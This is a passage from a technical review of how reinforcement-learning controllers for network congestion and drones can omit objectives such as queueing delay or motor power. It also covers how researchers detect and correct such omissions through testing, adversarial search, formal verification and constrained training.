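Average speed did best here, although it led a controller to block a ramp in Pan and colleagues' road-traffic experiment. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues judged every reward by the average wait of all vehicles, which gives little weight to waits on a quiet side road. They did not test pressure, because it requires measurements from neighbouring roads. They also left out pedestrians and the stage of the lights that serves them, so the results don't show how long pedestrians would wait.

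### Robots and drones

A drone's flight controller sets the speed of each motor many times a second. If its reward measures only tracking error (the difference between the rotation the pilot asks for and the rotation the drone achieves), the reward omits the motors' power use and how abruptly their commands change. Rapidly alternating commands can average out to the right movement while draining the battery and overheating the motors.

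*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the problem in a simple task with no noise or complicated physics. At each step, the controller sees its distance from a goal and chooses how far to move. The best action is to move exactly that distance. Standard learning algorithms instead produced controllers that kept overshooting the goal with large moves in one direction or the other.

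Their correction, called CAPS, changes the training objective to

J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S

J is the usual objective, and the λ values are weights. L_T is the difference between the controller's current action and its next one, and penalizing it discourages sudden changes over time. L_S is the difference between the controller's actions in two nearly identical situations, and penalizing it stops small measurement errors from causing large changes in the motors.

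In simulation, Mysore and colleagues trained drone controllers on tracking error alone, with and without CAPS. Both versions tracked the pilot's commands about equally well, but the CAPS version's peak motor output was less than 20 per cent of the other's. This is the most direct evidence of harm from the omission. The researchers did not fly the version without CAPS because it would probably have been unsafe.

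On a real drone, they compared CAPS with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller, and with a hand-tuned PID controller, a standard type that adjusts its output according to the size, duration and trend of the error. They also tested each CAPS penalty separately. Lower values are better in every column.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current (amps) | Roughness of commands |
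|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.30 |
| Penalty on changes over time only | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.10 |
| Penalty on differences between similar situations only | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both penalties) | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight. At these rates, an ideal 1.5 amp-hour battery would last about 19 minutes instead of four. But tracking error was 79 per cent higher with CAPS. Mysore and colleagues considered this error acceptable for flight, but a pilot who needs precise control might prefer PID, which had the lowest error and used about a third as much current as Neuroflight. Mysore and colleagues also report less heating and wear with CAPS, but measured only current, roughness and tracking error.

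Neuroflight's reward already penalised jerky commands, so the comparison with it does not test the effect of a missing reward term. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) lists the reward's five parts, including a penalty for high motor acceleration and a reward for low motor output while the tracking error is small. This reward consistently produced smooth control in simulation, but the motors still oscillated and heated up in real flight, a problem that checking the reward and the simulated flights would not have revealed. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the controllers had adapted too closely to the simulator.

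Filtering the commands after training may not fix this either. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained controller in their simple task, some caused mild overshooting and one caused a complete loss of control. The controller had learned how the system responded without a filter, so it overcompensated when a filter changed that response.

The effect of smoother commands on reward varies with the task. In a simulated pendulum task, CAPS made one algorithm's commands almost seven times smoother but lowered its average reward from −146 to −188, because the pendulum took longer to reach its goal. For a simulated four-legged robot, average reward rose with CAPS for all four algorithms that Mysore and colleagues tried, although rewards varied widely between training runs.

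CAPS penalises changes in the commands but omits their size, so a motor that runs constantly at full power incurs no penalty for changes over time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) reports that controllers trained with the CAPS penalties occasionally used excessive thrust to reduce tracking errors quickly. The researchers added a third penalty for the difference between each command and a nominal one, such as the thrust each rotor needs to hover, which is a quarter of the drone's weight.

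*Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) uses all three penalties and still lists overheating and mechanical failure among the risks of oscillating motor commands. Its weight on command size is 0.6, compared with 0.4 and 0.3 for the two original CAPS penalties.

A heavy smoothness penalty can also prevent useful manoeuvres. For example, it discourages the quick changes in motor commands that a drone needs to turn sharply around an obstacle. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (2024) therefore scales the task and smoothness rewards to the same range, from 0 to 1, before combining them. The smoothness weight then sets how much smoothness matters relative to the task, which avoids the mismatch of units in Aurora's reward.

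## How omitted objectives are detected

Researchers found most of the omissions described so far by measuring something the reward did not include, such as waiting times at the Manchester junction. This takes little effort, so a team with a new controller would normally do it first. The team can then change the test conditions, retrain the controller, train a second system to make it fail, or try to prove how it will behave. Published standards and live trials add measures and people from outside the team.

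### Delay under load

The basic test measures the round-trip time on an idle link and again during a transfer long enough to fill the buffer. The difference is the queueing delay. The measuring packets should belong to a separate connection that shares the queue, so that they wait as long as a call's packets would.

The team should report high percentiles as well as the average. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, measured four controllers on emulated links with changing capacity. Two of them were Orca and Canopy, which are both learned:

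| Controller | Capacity used | Average queueing delay | 95th-percentile queueing delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 94.3% | 19.2 ms | 45.5 ms |
| BBR | 81.5% | 6.0 ms | 22.2 ms |
| Orca | 81.4% | 4.3 ms | 12.5 ms |
| Vegas | 70.9% | 2.9 ms | 6.5 ms |

Canopy would easily win a comparison of throughput alone. On a plot of throughput against delay, BBR is worse than Orca because it used almost the same share of the capacity but had longer queues. The plot does not rank Canopy, Orca and Vegas. A user would choose Canopy for an overnight backup but might choose Vegas for a competitive game.

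Chen and colleagues also ran Orca with errors of up to 50 per cent in its readings of the lowest round-trip time. Its average queueing delay fell slightly, from 4.3 to 4.2 ms, but the 95th percentile rose from 12.5 to 16.8 ms. Anyone who looked only at the average would have missed this increase.

These measurements can show that delay is high, but not why. The reward may omit delay, training may have stopped too early, or other traffic may be filling the queue.

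### Changing the buffer size

A sender that fills every buffer and a sender that limits its own queue can look identical on one link. Suppose that one sender always fills the buffer, while another keeps at most 5 ms of data in the queue. On a 100 Mbps link, their queueing delays would be:

| Buffer | Sender that fills the buffer | Sender that stops at 5 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 KB | 3 ms | 3 ms |
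| 375 KB | 30 ms | 5 ms |
| 750 KB | 60 ms | 5 ms |
| 3.75 MB | 300 ms | 5 ms |

A test with only the smallest buffer would miss the difference. By testing several sizes, the team can see whether delay keeps growing with the buffer. Vivace's designers used this method to show the effect of their delay term. Chen and colleagues used a buffer of twice the bandwidth-delay product throughout, so their results don't show whether Canopy would keep its average delay near 19 ms in a larger buffer.

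The range of buffer sizes tested should include small ones too, because a controller can fail differently there. The first version of BBR caused sustained packet loss when several BBR senders shared a buffer smaller than about one and a half bandwidth-delay products. Tests with only deep buffers would not have shown this.

The team should also repeat the tests with competing traffic. One useful test is to run a long upload through the same queue as a 3 Mbps call and measure the delay of the call's packets. The router must use an ordinary shared queue, since fair queueing could hide the harm to the call.

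### Changing one term and retraining

If delay is high, the team can change one term in the reward, retrain the controller and compare the results. If the reward already has a delay term, setting its weight to zero shows how much it contributes. If delay hardly changes, the term probably had too little weight, as the delay term in Aurora's formula would on 100 Mbps links. If the reward has no delay term, the team can add one and see whether the queue gets shorter.

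Checking one retrained controller is not enough, because training involves chance. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Amir, Schapira and Katz trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until their average rewards were similar to the original's. The copies still differed in when they might fail to slow down under heavy congestion. Some could fail only if the ratio of sending rate to arrival rate had at least doubled or halved within their recent history. For others, failure depended on the absolute size of that ratio.

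Suppose a team trains five controllers with a delay term and five without, and every controller with the term has shorter queues than every controller without it. If the term had no effect, this would happen by chance once in 252 comparisons. With one controller of each kind, the one with the term would have the shorter queue by chance half the time.

This method tests a term that someone has already chosen. Its results also depend on the test conditions. With a 7.5 KB buffer, both groups would have short queues, and the team might wrongly conclude that the delay term was unnecessary.

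### Training an adversary

A team can test only a limited number of conditions by hand, so Chen and colleagues built CCLab to search for difficult ones automatically. It trains an adversary, a second reinforcement learning system that observes a congestion controller and changes its measurements or the link's capacity to make the controller perform badly.

Their first adversary received the negative of the reward used to train Orca and Canopy. That reward is

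R = (throughput − λ × loss) ÷ maximum bandwidth × D

Here λ is the weight on loss. D is 1 when the round-trip time is at most γ times its lowest value. Above that, D is γ times the lowest round-trip time divided by the current one, so the reward falls as delay rises.

An adversary can lower R by reducing throughput or by increasing delay. If there is no loss, the controller uses 90 per cent of the bandwidth and D is 1, then R is 0.9. Halving throughput lowers R to 0.45, and so does doubling the round-trip time beyond the tolerated level. The lower throughput could leave a call unaffected, but the longer delay could ruin it.

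The trained adversaries mainly increased delay for Orca and Canopy, but they reduced both throughput and delay for BBR and Vegas. Sending less data shortens the queue, which lowers delay, so it was unclear whether BBR and Vegas had failed or had only made a different trade-off between throughput and delay.

An adversary that maximizes the negative of the controller's reward is even less useful for finding an omission. If the controller's reward has no delay term, neither does its negative, so the adversary gets no reward for lengthening the queue. It could test millions of conditions without searching for the harm the designers missed.

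Chen and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a reward of its own:

adversary's reward = −(share of capacity used) − penalty

The penalty applies when queueing delay is below the controller's normal average in both the latest measurement and the mean of the last five. The adversary therefore scores best by making the controller waste capacity while delay stays at or above its usual level, so a shorter queue cannot justify the drop in throughput.

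In the more realistic tests, the adversary set the link's capacity between 1 and 96 Mbps. At first it jumped back and forth between the extremes, which would defeat almost any controller. Chen and colleagues then limited the average change between steps to 48 Mbps and used random capacity changes with the same limits as a baseline. They ran all six controllers on every recorded sequence of capacities, including those created to defeat a different controller. The table compares the baseline with the sequence created to defeat CUBIC:

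| Controller | Capacity used, baseline | Capacity used, CUBIC's sequence | Average queueing delay, baseline | Average queueing delay, CUBIC's sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 95.6% | 85.5% | 13 ms | 72 ms |
| Canopy | 89.7% | 88.5% | 17 ms | 79 ms |
| CUBIC | 94.5% | 86.8% | 12 ms | 44 ms |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 50.1% | 2 ms | 17 ms |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 90.1% | 15 ms | 46 ms |
| LP | 85.6% | 80.2% | 7 ms | 33 ms |

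Illinois and LP are older hand-written algorithms that also respond to delay. Across all the sequences, the largest drop in capacity used was 12 percentage points for Orca and 7 for Canopy, compared with 17 to 30 for the four hand-written controllers. Chen and colleagues concluded that the learned controllers were more robust.

The controllers rank differently in the delay columns. On CUBIC's sequence, Canopy lost only about one percentage point of utilisation, but its queueing delay more than quadrupled and was the longest of the six, followed by Orca's. Some of this delay was unavoidable, because an existing queue takes longer to drain when capacity falls, but all six controllers faced the same changes in capacity.

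Chen and colleagues targeted throughput, arguing that most applications that use TCP are not sensitive to delay and that the round-trip time is usually much longer than the queueing delay. The second reason doesn't fit their tests, where the link delay was 10 ms and the average queueing delay reached 79 ms. They note that a different adversary reward could target delay or fairness. For example, to detect that a delay objective was omitted, a team could reward the adversary for lengthening the queue while the controller still uses at least its normal share of the capacity.

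The recorded sequences are also useful afterwards. One sequence that repeatedly raised and lowered capacity revealed a weakness in LP, which is designed to give way to other traffic. The queue built up over several cycles until LP sharply reduced its window, and LP then recovered too slowly to use the next rise in capacity. The sequence created to defeat Canopy reduced LP's throughput even more than the one created to defeat LP, so a team can reuse old sequences to test new controllers.

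Chen and colleagues also retrained Orca with some of these sequences. On the sequence created to defeat it, Orca's utilisation rose from 85 to 92 per cent and queueing delay fell from 62 to 58 ms. On ordinary simulated links, utilisation rose by one percentage point, but queueing delay rose from 14 to 21 ms. Chen and colleagues describe performance on normal workloads as comparable, but the added delay may matter to some users.

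### Formal checks of a trained policy

Formal verification can prove that a neural network has no failures, at least for a precisely stated property of a small network. An adversary that finds no failure does not prove this. A verifier receives the network, a range of inputs and a forbidden output, and either finds an input in that range that produces that output or proves that none exists.

One property worth checking is "if delay is rising and the queue is long, do not speed up". Aurora observes how fast delay is changing and the ratio of current delay to the lowest delay so far. The property could therefore be:

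If delay is growing by at least 0.01 seconds per second and is at least twice its minimum in each of the last ten steps, the sending rate does not increase.

On the 100 Mbps link with a 30 ms base round-trip time, this covers cases where the round-trip time is at least 60 ms and the sender exceeds capacity by at least 1 Mbps. The verifier would search for an input that meets these conditions but makes the sender speed up.

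Even a proof of this property would not rule out a full queue, because the condition no longer applies once the queue stops growing. A sender could then hold its rate steady and keep the buffer full. The team would also have to check that the sender eventually slows down if delay stays high.

Checking what a sender eventually does requires examining a series of decisions. Amir and colleagues' tool, whiRL 2.0, searches for k decisions in a row, from any starting point, in which the sender never slows down. If no such series exists, the sender must slow down at least once in every k decisions, however long it runs. If one does exist, the result may be inconclusive, and the tool tries a larger k.

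Amir and colleagues tested Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM, a learned scheduler for computing jobs. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) later used a different method on Aurora in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*. Their verifier checks whether two nearly identical inputs can lead the controller to opposite decisions.

| System | Property | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
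| Aurora | With low delay and no loss, it eventually speeds up | Proved |
| Aurora | With low delay and heavy loss, it eventually slows down | Proved, but later refuted |
| Aurora | With low delay and no loss, it never slows down at the next step | Refuted |
| Aurora | A slightly lower delay never changes its decision from speeding up to slowing down | Proved for 70% of each input's range, refuted for the full range |
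| Pensieve | When downloads are slow, it lowers the resolution before the video ends | Proved for downloads of 4 to 15 seconds per chunk |
| DeepRM | When no computing capacity is free, it waits | Refuted |

A formal check can do more than find a single bad case. For example, a check of DeepRM found that when all the jobs in the queue were identical, DeepRM always ranked starting the second job above waiting, even when there was no capacity to run it.

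Amir and colleagues needed about 4.5 hours to prove that Aurora eventually slows down under heavy loss. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents another verifier, rechecked this property and found it false. It reports that whiRL's designers confirmed the mistake, which it attributes to an incorrect encoding. It also lists a property very similar to the first one in the table as refuted. A proof is therefore reliable only if the property is encoded correctly for the verifier.

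Amir and colleagues' two proofs about Aurora assume that delay stays close to its minimum, so neither covers a filling queue. Under the limits in *Reinfier and Reintrainer*, the round-trip time on a path with a 30 ms minimum would never exceed 30.3 ms. A proof that Aurora responds correctly to loss within those limits does not show how it responds to a queue of 60 or 600 ms.

*Reinfier and Reintrainer* comes closer to checking the property about rising delay. It examines how high delay and its growth must be before Aurora is certain to slow down, and finds that the guarantee holds for only part of the range tested. However, these checks cover only cases where the sender transmits at least twice as fast as data arrives, even though a sender can fill a home buffer by exceeding capacity by only 1 to 5 per cent.

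In a related check with steady delay, Aurora was guaranteed to slow down only once delay reached about 98 times the minimum, or 2.9 seconds on a 30 ms path. It might often slow down much earlier, because the guarantee has to cover the worst combination of inputs. The figure is also uncertain because the check's published definition has inconsistent limits for delay.

Zangooei and colleagues' result also depends on the range of inputs checked. Their version of Aurora has nine inputs, so 70 per cent of each input's range covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4 per cent, of the possible combinations. Only one of their three verifiers could finish checking the full range, and it found violations. Some of these may involve input combinations that no real link would produce, so a team would have to reproduce them on a link before deciding how serious they are.

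Verification works best on small networks. Halving the width of Pensieve's hidden layers reduced the number of unresolved queries by up to 45 per cent, with similar reward. Zangooei and colleagues also had to use a retrained version of Aurora whose neurons were easier to analyse, so their results do not apply directly to the original. *Canopy* (2024) instead verifies chosen properties during training and produces a controller with a certificate that it satisfies them.

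### Standards that specify what to measure

A team does not have to invent its own list of measures. Duke and Fairhurst (2025), in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, set out the IETF's current guidance on evaluating proposed algorithms. It replaced a 2007 version and includes several checks that would help to expose omitted delay:

- An algorithm ought to avoid keeping excessive queues in the network.
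- Developers must test it against standard algorithms, and the harm to other traffic includes added delay and packet loss.
- Tests should cover a representative range of bandwidths, delays and queue depths, and must include an ordinary queue that discards packets when full.
- Developers should consider how the algorithm affects calls and other real-time traffic.

Duke and Fairhurst set no general limits for these measures, so the IETF community has to judge whether, for example, an extra 50 ms of queueing delay is acceptable. Testing against real calls is also difficult because many widely used real-time algorithms lack complete public specifications.

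The guidance applies to algorithms that developers want the IETF to publish, but anyone can still deploy others. CUBIC and BBR were in wide use before the IETF had fully reviewed them. The IETF published CUBIC as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards process, in 2023, although according to the guidance CUBIC does not address bufferbloat.

The IETF is also working on a test that people could run on their own connections. Paasch, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness under Working Conditions*, propose reporting round trips per minute (RPM) on a busy connection, along with upload and download speeds and idle delay. The March 2024 revision measures the times in milliseconds. Converted to seconds, its formula is:

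RPM = 60 ÷ [(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) ÷ 6 + t₄ ÷ 2]

The first three times are for opening a new connection, setting up encryption and making a web request over it. The fourth is for a web request over a connection that is already busy. Each is a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out extreme values. If every exchange takes exactly one round trip, RPM is 60 divided by the round-trip time:

| Connection | Idle round-trip time | Busy round-trip time | RPM when busy |
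|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbps with a full 750 KB buffer | 30 ms | 90 ms | 667 |
| 10 Mbps with a full 750 KB buffer | 30 ms | 630 ms | 95 |
| Gettys's home connection | under 10 ms | 1.2 s | 50 |

The test is still a draft. It reached the working group's final review in December 2023, but returned to ordinary drafting in November 2024 after a large revision. The October 2025 revision expired in April 2026, although the IETF's page lists the latest revision as active. Several implementations exist, including one in macOS.

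Its designers are still discussing which delays matter most. In *Responsiveness under Working Conditions*, a March 2025 slide presentation on the draft, Cheshire (2025) asked makers of videoconferencing software whether the test measured the delay they cared about and whether they preferred the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile. An average that discards extreme values could miss the brief spikes that interrupt a call.

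### Guardrails and complaints in live trials

Laboratory links cannot reproduce every router, radio signal and household, so a live trial can compare the old and new controllers on real connections. The team also needs guardrail measures, which must not worsen by more than an agreed amount even if the main result improves. For example, a trial of a faster upload algorithm might use upload time as the main result, with a guardrail that allows 99th-percentile call delay to increase by at most 10 ms.

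The choice of percentile determines whether the guardrail protects a small group. Suppose every household starts with a delay of 30 ms, and the new algorithm adds 600 ms in the 2 per cent that have large buffers and slow uplinks. Average delay rises by 12 ms and the 95th percentile stays at 30 ms, but the 99th percentile rises to 630 ms. If only 0.5 per cent of households had the problem, the 99th percentile would stay at 30 ms too, so the team should examine slow connections separately.

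The team should assign whole households, rather than individual connections, to the old or new algorithm, so that most of the harm an algorithm causes stays within its own group. Otherwise, an upload using the new algorithm might delay a call in the same house that uses the old one. That delay would count against the old algorithm, and both could look equally bad.

Duke and Fairhurst recommend deploying algorithms that the IETF classes as experimental only where someone is actively measuring them and can switch them off if they cause problems. They also advise against making these algorithms the default. A limit on delay gives the team a clear reason to stop a trial, but only if someone sets it before seeing how much throughput has improved.

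User complaints can reveal problems that the team did not think to measure. But complaints are often vague, as when Gettys's family told him that the Internet was slow, and people may blame the call software instead of a backup running in another room. People may also not complain at all. Paasch and colleagues observe that people consider it normal for a video call to have problems while someone else at home is uploading photos, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that delay is acceptable.

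### Someone has to suspect the missing quantity

None of these methods can reliably find an objective that nobody has thought of. A team has to choose what to plot, which reward term to change, what the adversary should attack and which measures should stop a trial. Zangooei and colleagues relied on expert knowledge for all their properties. They suggest identifying some properties automatically from how a controller's decisions change with its inputs, but this would not reveal a quantity the controller never observes.

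Standards have the same limitation. Nagle described the dangers of very large buffers in 1985, but the IETF's 2000 congestion control principles did not discuss bufferbloat. A team that followed those principles could still have failed to test for it. A complaint can reveal a problem that no list includes, but someone still has to trace a frozen call to the upload that caused it and start measuring delay.

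## How designers keep delay and other objectives in force

One way to fix a controller that neglects delay is to add a weighted delay penalty to its reward, as Vivace's designers did. The right weight depends on the link's speed and how people use it, and the designer rarely knows either. Designers can also replace the weight with a limit on delay, let applications supply the weights, or enforce rules on the controller during training. Network operators can protect users from delay at the router, whatever reward the sender uses.

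### A limit instead of a weight

It is easier to say how much delay a call can tolerate than how many megabits per second a millisecond is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state the limit directly:

maximise average throughput, subject to average queueing delay ≤ d

Training subtracts a penalty of λ(D − d) from the reward, where D is the measured average delay. The weight λ, called a multiplier, changes after every round of training:

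λ = max(0, λ + η(D − d))

The multiplier λ rises when delay is above the limit and falls when delay is below it. The step size η sets how fast λ changes. λ can't fall below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward delay.

Suppose the limit is 10 ms, η is 0.01 per ms and λ starts at zero. The controller fills the 750 KB buffer on the 100 Mbps link, so the measured delay is 60 ms. One update gives

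λ = 0 + 0.01 × (60 − 10) = 0.5

Suppose also that each per cent of capacity used earns one point, and that capacity varies enough for a 60 ms queue to earn 5 points more than a 4 ms queue. With λ at 0.5, the penalty for the extra 56 ms subtracts 28 points, so training now favours the short queue. If a designer had instead guessed a fixed weight of 0.05, the penalty would have been only 2.8 points and the queue would have stayed full. The multiplier also corrects for mismatched units. If throughput were in packets per second, as in Aurora's reward, λ would keep rising until the penalty was large enough to shorten the queue.

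The short queue is now below the limit, so each round lowers λ by 0.06. After seven rounds λ is 0.08, the extra 56 ms subtracts only 4.5 points, and the full queue again scores higher than the short one. The controller may therefore swing between the two queues. If it has a 60 ms queue for 10.7 per cent of the time and a 4 ms queue for the rest, its average delay is 10 ms, which meets the limit, but its 95th percentile delay is 60 ms.

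The limit would also permit the brief 600 ms spikes described earlier, which average 10 ms over a call. Averaging over training links can also hide a bad link, since 99 links with 5 ms of delay and one with 505 ms average 10 ms.

The designer can instead limit the tail of the delay distribution, for example by requiring that at most 1 per cent of packets wait longer than 20 ms. The same update works with the share of late packets in place of D and 0.01 in place of d. However, long delays are rare, so the training procedure has fewer measurements to learn from. Like goodput, this limit also counts all late packets equally.

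A limit can also be impossible to meet. If other senders keep the queue at 60 ms, λ rises by 0.5 in every round whatever the controller does. After 20 rounds, each millisecond of delay subtracts 10 points from the reward, and the controller learns to give up nearly all its throughput for a tiny reduction in delay. Capping λ prevents this, but the designer then has to guess the cap, as they would a fixed weight.

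*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the learned controller Canopy. The researchers started with a constraint on how the controller responds to delay, enforced through a multiplier. Solving the problem properly would have required searching over multipliers and allowing random mixtures of controllers, much like the alternation between two queues above. They instead settled for fixed weights of 0.25 on the constraint and 0.75 on the ordinary reward.

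### Weights as an input

A backup and a video call need different weights, but a controller such as Aurora has its weights fixed during training. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Congestion Control*, made the weights an input to the neural network. Their controller, MOCC, receives three weights that add up to 1, along with its network measurements, and its reward in training uses the same weights:

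reward = w₁ × (throughput ÷ capacity) + w₂ × (base delay ÷ measured delay) + w₃ × (1 − loss)

The table shows how much a full 750 KB buffer on the 100 Mbps link lowers this reward, for weights that Ma and colleagues tested. The reward is always 1 when the queue is empty, throughput is full and there is no loss.

| Weights on throughput, delay and loss | Use | Reward with a full buffer | Fall in throughput that would cost as much |
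|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | File transfer | 1.00 | None |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Video streaming | 0.93 | 8% of capacity |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | Video call | 0.67 | 83% of capacity |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | Lowest delay | 0.47 | More than the whole link |

Training on every possible set of weights would take too long, so Ma and colleagues chose 36 sets spread over the whole range. They first trained on three of them, then moved repeatedly from each set to a similar one, training for only a few steps each time. This works because similar weights require similar behaviour, and it was 18 times faster than training for each set separately.

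When an application arrives with new weights, MOCC starts from behaviour suited to similar weights and continues to learn. In one test it adapted in under five minutes, 14 times as fast as Aurora. Each later training step also includes a randomly chosen older set of weights, to preserve what MOCC learned for them. MOCC's reward on an old task fell by less than 5 per cent, while Aurora's fell from 916 to 156.

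MOCC was trained on links of 1 to 5 Mbps but also did well on links of 10 to 50 Mbps. On one set of these faster links, its delay was up to 19 per cent below BBR's. It also beat the other algorithms across 1,000 combinations of weights and network conditions, but Ma and colleagues scored every algorithm by MOCC's own reward, which most of the others were not designed to maximise.

MOCC's shorter inter-packet delay in the real-time video test may mainly reflect higher throughput rather than lower latency. The delay averaged 3.0 ms, compared with 7.9 ms for CUBIC. Inter-packet delay normally means the gap between one packet and the next, which is just as short when the queue is full as when it is empty. For a continuous stream of 1,500-byte packets, those gaps correspond to throughputs of about 4 and 1.5 Mbps.

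MOCC also makes it easy to leave delay out again. For file transfers, Ma and colleagues set the weights on delay and loss to zero. Transfers finished 1.6 per cent sooner than with CUBIC, but the comparison covered only completion times, so the gain might have come with a longer queue. Anyone on a call over the same link would have had no control over those weights. When MOCC senders with different weights shared a link, those with more weight on throughput got more bandwidth, and the ratio between two senders' throughputs ranged from 0.43 to 2.04. An application's developer therefore has a reason to ask for more weight on throughput than users need.

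Ma and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights still takes human expertise. The reward formula also needs care. Xia, Chen and colleagues, in *A Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, built a different controller, also called MOCC, that takes preferences as an input. When its reward used raw measurements, the controller's throughput fell to zero on links faster than 60 Mbps, which were outside its training range. The reward also penalised very long delays too weakly to stop the congestion window's growth in time. The researchers had to rescale the measurements for the preferences to have the intended effect.

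### Objectives from applications and services

MOCC's weights cover a fixed list of three measures. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Application-Specific TCP Congestion-Control* (Xing and Shahzad, 2025) lets each application supply its own formula, which could include jitter (variation in delay) or any other network measure. A server in the home or office trains a small neural network for each application and sends it to the device, which only has to run it. If an application changes its objective, the server starts training from the neural network of another application with a similar objective.

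The server can't know in advance what an application will ask for, so the reward compares the objective with its own recent average:

score = α × min(C − largest throughput gap, 0) + (1 − α) × improvement

The reward is +1 if the score is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The throughput gap is the difference between this application's throughput and another's, and C is the largest gap that the network's manager considers fair. Improvement is the current value of the objective minus its recent average, ignoring changes within a set tolerance.

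This design handles any objective, but it rewards changes in performance rather than good performance. If a call application is set to prefer low delay and everyone has a fair share, a constant delay earns zero reward whether it is 5 ms or 600 ms. A controller could earn more by letting delay rise slowly within the tolerance and then cutting it sharply than by keeping it low throughout.

Even so, Xing and Shahzad's system kept delay low in simulations of three networks with 2 Mbps bottlenecks. When the applications' objective was low delay, the system had lower delay than two other learned controllers and an older TCP algorithm in all three. CUBIC had lower delay than the system in two of them, which Xing and Shahzad attribute to CUBIC's low throughput. Their fairness tests gave all the applications the same objective, so they didn't cover a call that needs low delay sharing a queue with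 a backup that needs high throughput.

One system that companies already use adjusts its objective for each service. *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues, 2025) describes six years of experience at Compira Labs, a company that tunes Vivace for video and download services. The senders run Vivace as usual and adjust their rates within milliseconds. Every 10 to 20 minutes, cloud software changes Vivace's settings, including its weights on loss and on growth in delay, separately for each service and group of destinations.

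The cloud software has a reward of its own. It tries a small random change to the settings, measures the reward over the next interval and uses the result to decide which way to move them. Cohen and colleagues give this example for game downloads:

reward = throughput in Mbps − 10 × loss in per cent

This reward has no delay term, although Vivace, the sender that the cloud software controls, does. Whether the software keeps Vivace's delay term therefore depends on how the term affects throughput and loss. On the link with changing conditions described earlier, Vivace got 49 Mbps with 4.9 per cent loss without the term, and 46 Mbps with 3.3 per cent loss with it. The example reward is 0 without the term and 13 with it, so the software would keep it. On a link with deep buffers and hardly any loss, the software would choose whichever settings delivered more data, however long the queue.

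Services may also report users' experience too slowly for the cloud software to use. TikTok, for instance, sent its quality scores only once a day. Cohen and colleagues replaced them with a surrogate reward, a weighted sum of quickly available measures that had correlated with the scores, including average download throughput and median round-trip time. This brought delay into the reward, but a median does not capture how long the delays were in the slowest half of the measurements, and the correlation may weaken once the software starts to optimise the surrogate.

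The company's own field results are good:

| Service | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok videos, Southeast Asia | BBR | Higher throughput and slightly shorter round trips |
| TV streaming, two Latin American countries | CUBIC | 24% and 29% less of the viewing time spent stalled |
| Game downloads, North America | BBR | Median download time more than halved, with no harm to delay |

For TikTok, the cloud software learned to make the senders sensitive to delay and tolerant of loss. Cohen and colleagues explain that packets on mobile networks get lost for many reasons, whereas delay reliably indicated congestion in that region because its buffers are deep. In a separate emulated test, they used three rewards, each including the 75th percentile of round-trip time. The settings learned with more weight on delay and loss had shorter round trips and lower throughput, as intended.

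In addition to these rewards, Cohen and colleagues set a minimum for Vivace's loss penalty, partly to protect other traffic. The cloud software can't lower the penalty below it. A similar minimum for the delay penalty would keep that penalty in force even if a service's reward omitted delay.

### Treating the reward as evidence

All these methods use the designer's formula or weights as written. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment. That evidence may leave the designer's wishes uncertain in a new environment.

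Suppose again that a designer tests a sender only with the 37.5 KB buffer, where even a full queue adds too little delay to matter. A reward for throughput and low loss could satisfy the designer whether or not they care about delay, so choosing that reward is weak evidence that delay is unimportant.

Now the sender has to decide whether to fill the queue on the 10 Mbps uplink. Say that this gains one point of throughput and, if delay matters, costs one point per millisecond, or 600 points. If p is the probability that delay matters, the expected gain is

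1 − 600p

This is negative as soon as p exceeds about 0.17 per cent, so even a small doubt is enough to keep the queue short.

The method takes a lot of computation because it has to estimate how likely the designer would have been to write this reward under each possible intention. That requires working out what behaviour many different rewards would produce in the training environment, and for a neural network each reward could require a separate training run. Delay also has to be among the objectives considered, since the method can't assign a probability to one that nobody included. And a sender this cautious may avoid harmless behaviour, such as using the full speed of a link faster than any it trained on.

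Asking people is another way to reduce the uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the written reward and adds occasional human corrections. A person watches a short piece of the agent's behaviour and may replace one of its actions with a better one. Training then raises the estimated value of the better action until it exceeds all the others by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the agent values speeding up at 10 and slowing down at 9. If the person chooses slowing down, its value must rise by 1.5 relative to speeding up.

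The person doesn't have to be right every time, because the written reward also guides training. Jiang and colleagues report that the combination matched human preferences better than other methods in Atari games and simulated highway driving. But a congestion controller that acts every 30 ms makes 2,000 decisions a minute, and a person can't judge them without seeing the queue.

### Rules checked during training

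Verification after training can show that a controller breaks a rule, but the team then has to train another one and hope that it does better. Canopy runs the verifier during training and adds the result to the reward. Yang and colleagues built the early version on Orca, whose neural network multiplies CUBIC's congestion window by a factor between ¼ and 4. They gave it two rules, with queueing delay on a scale from 0 to 1:

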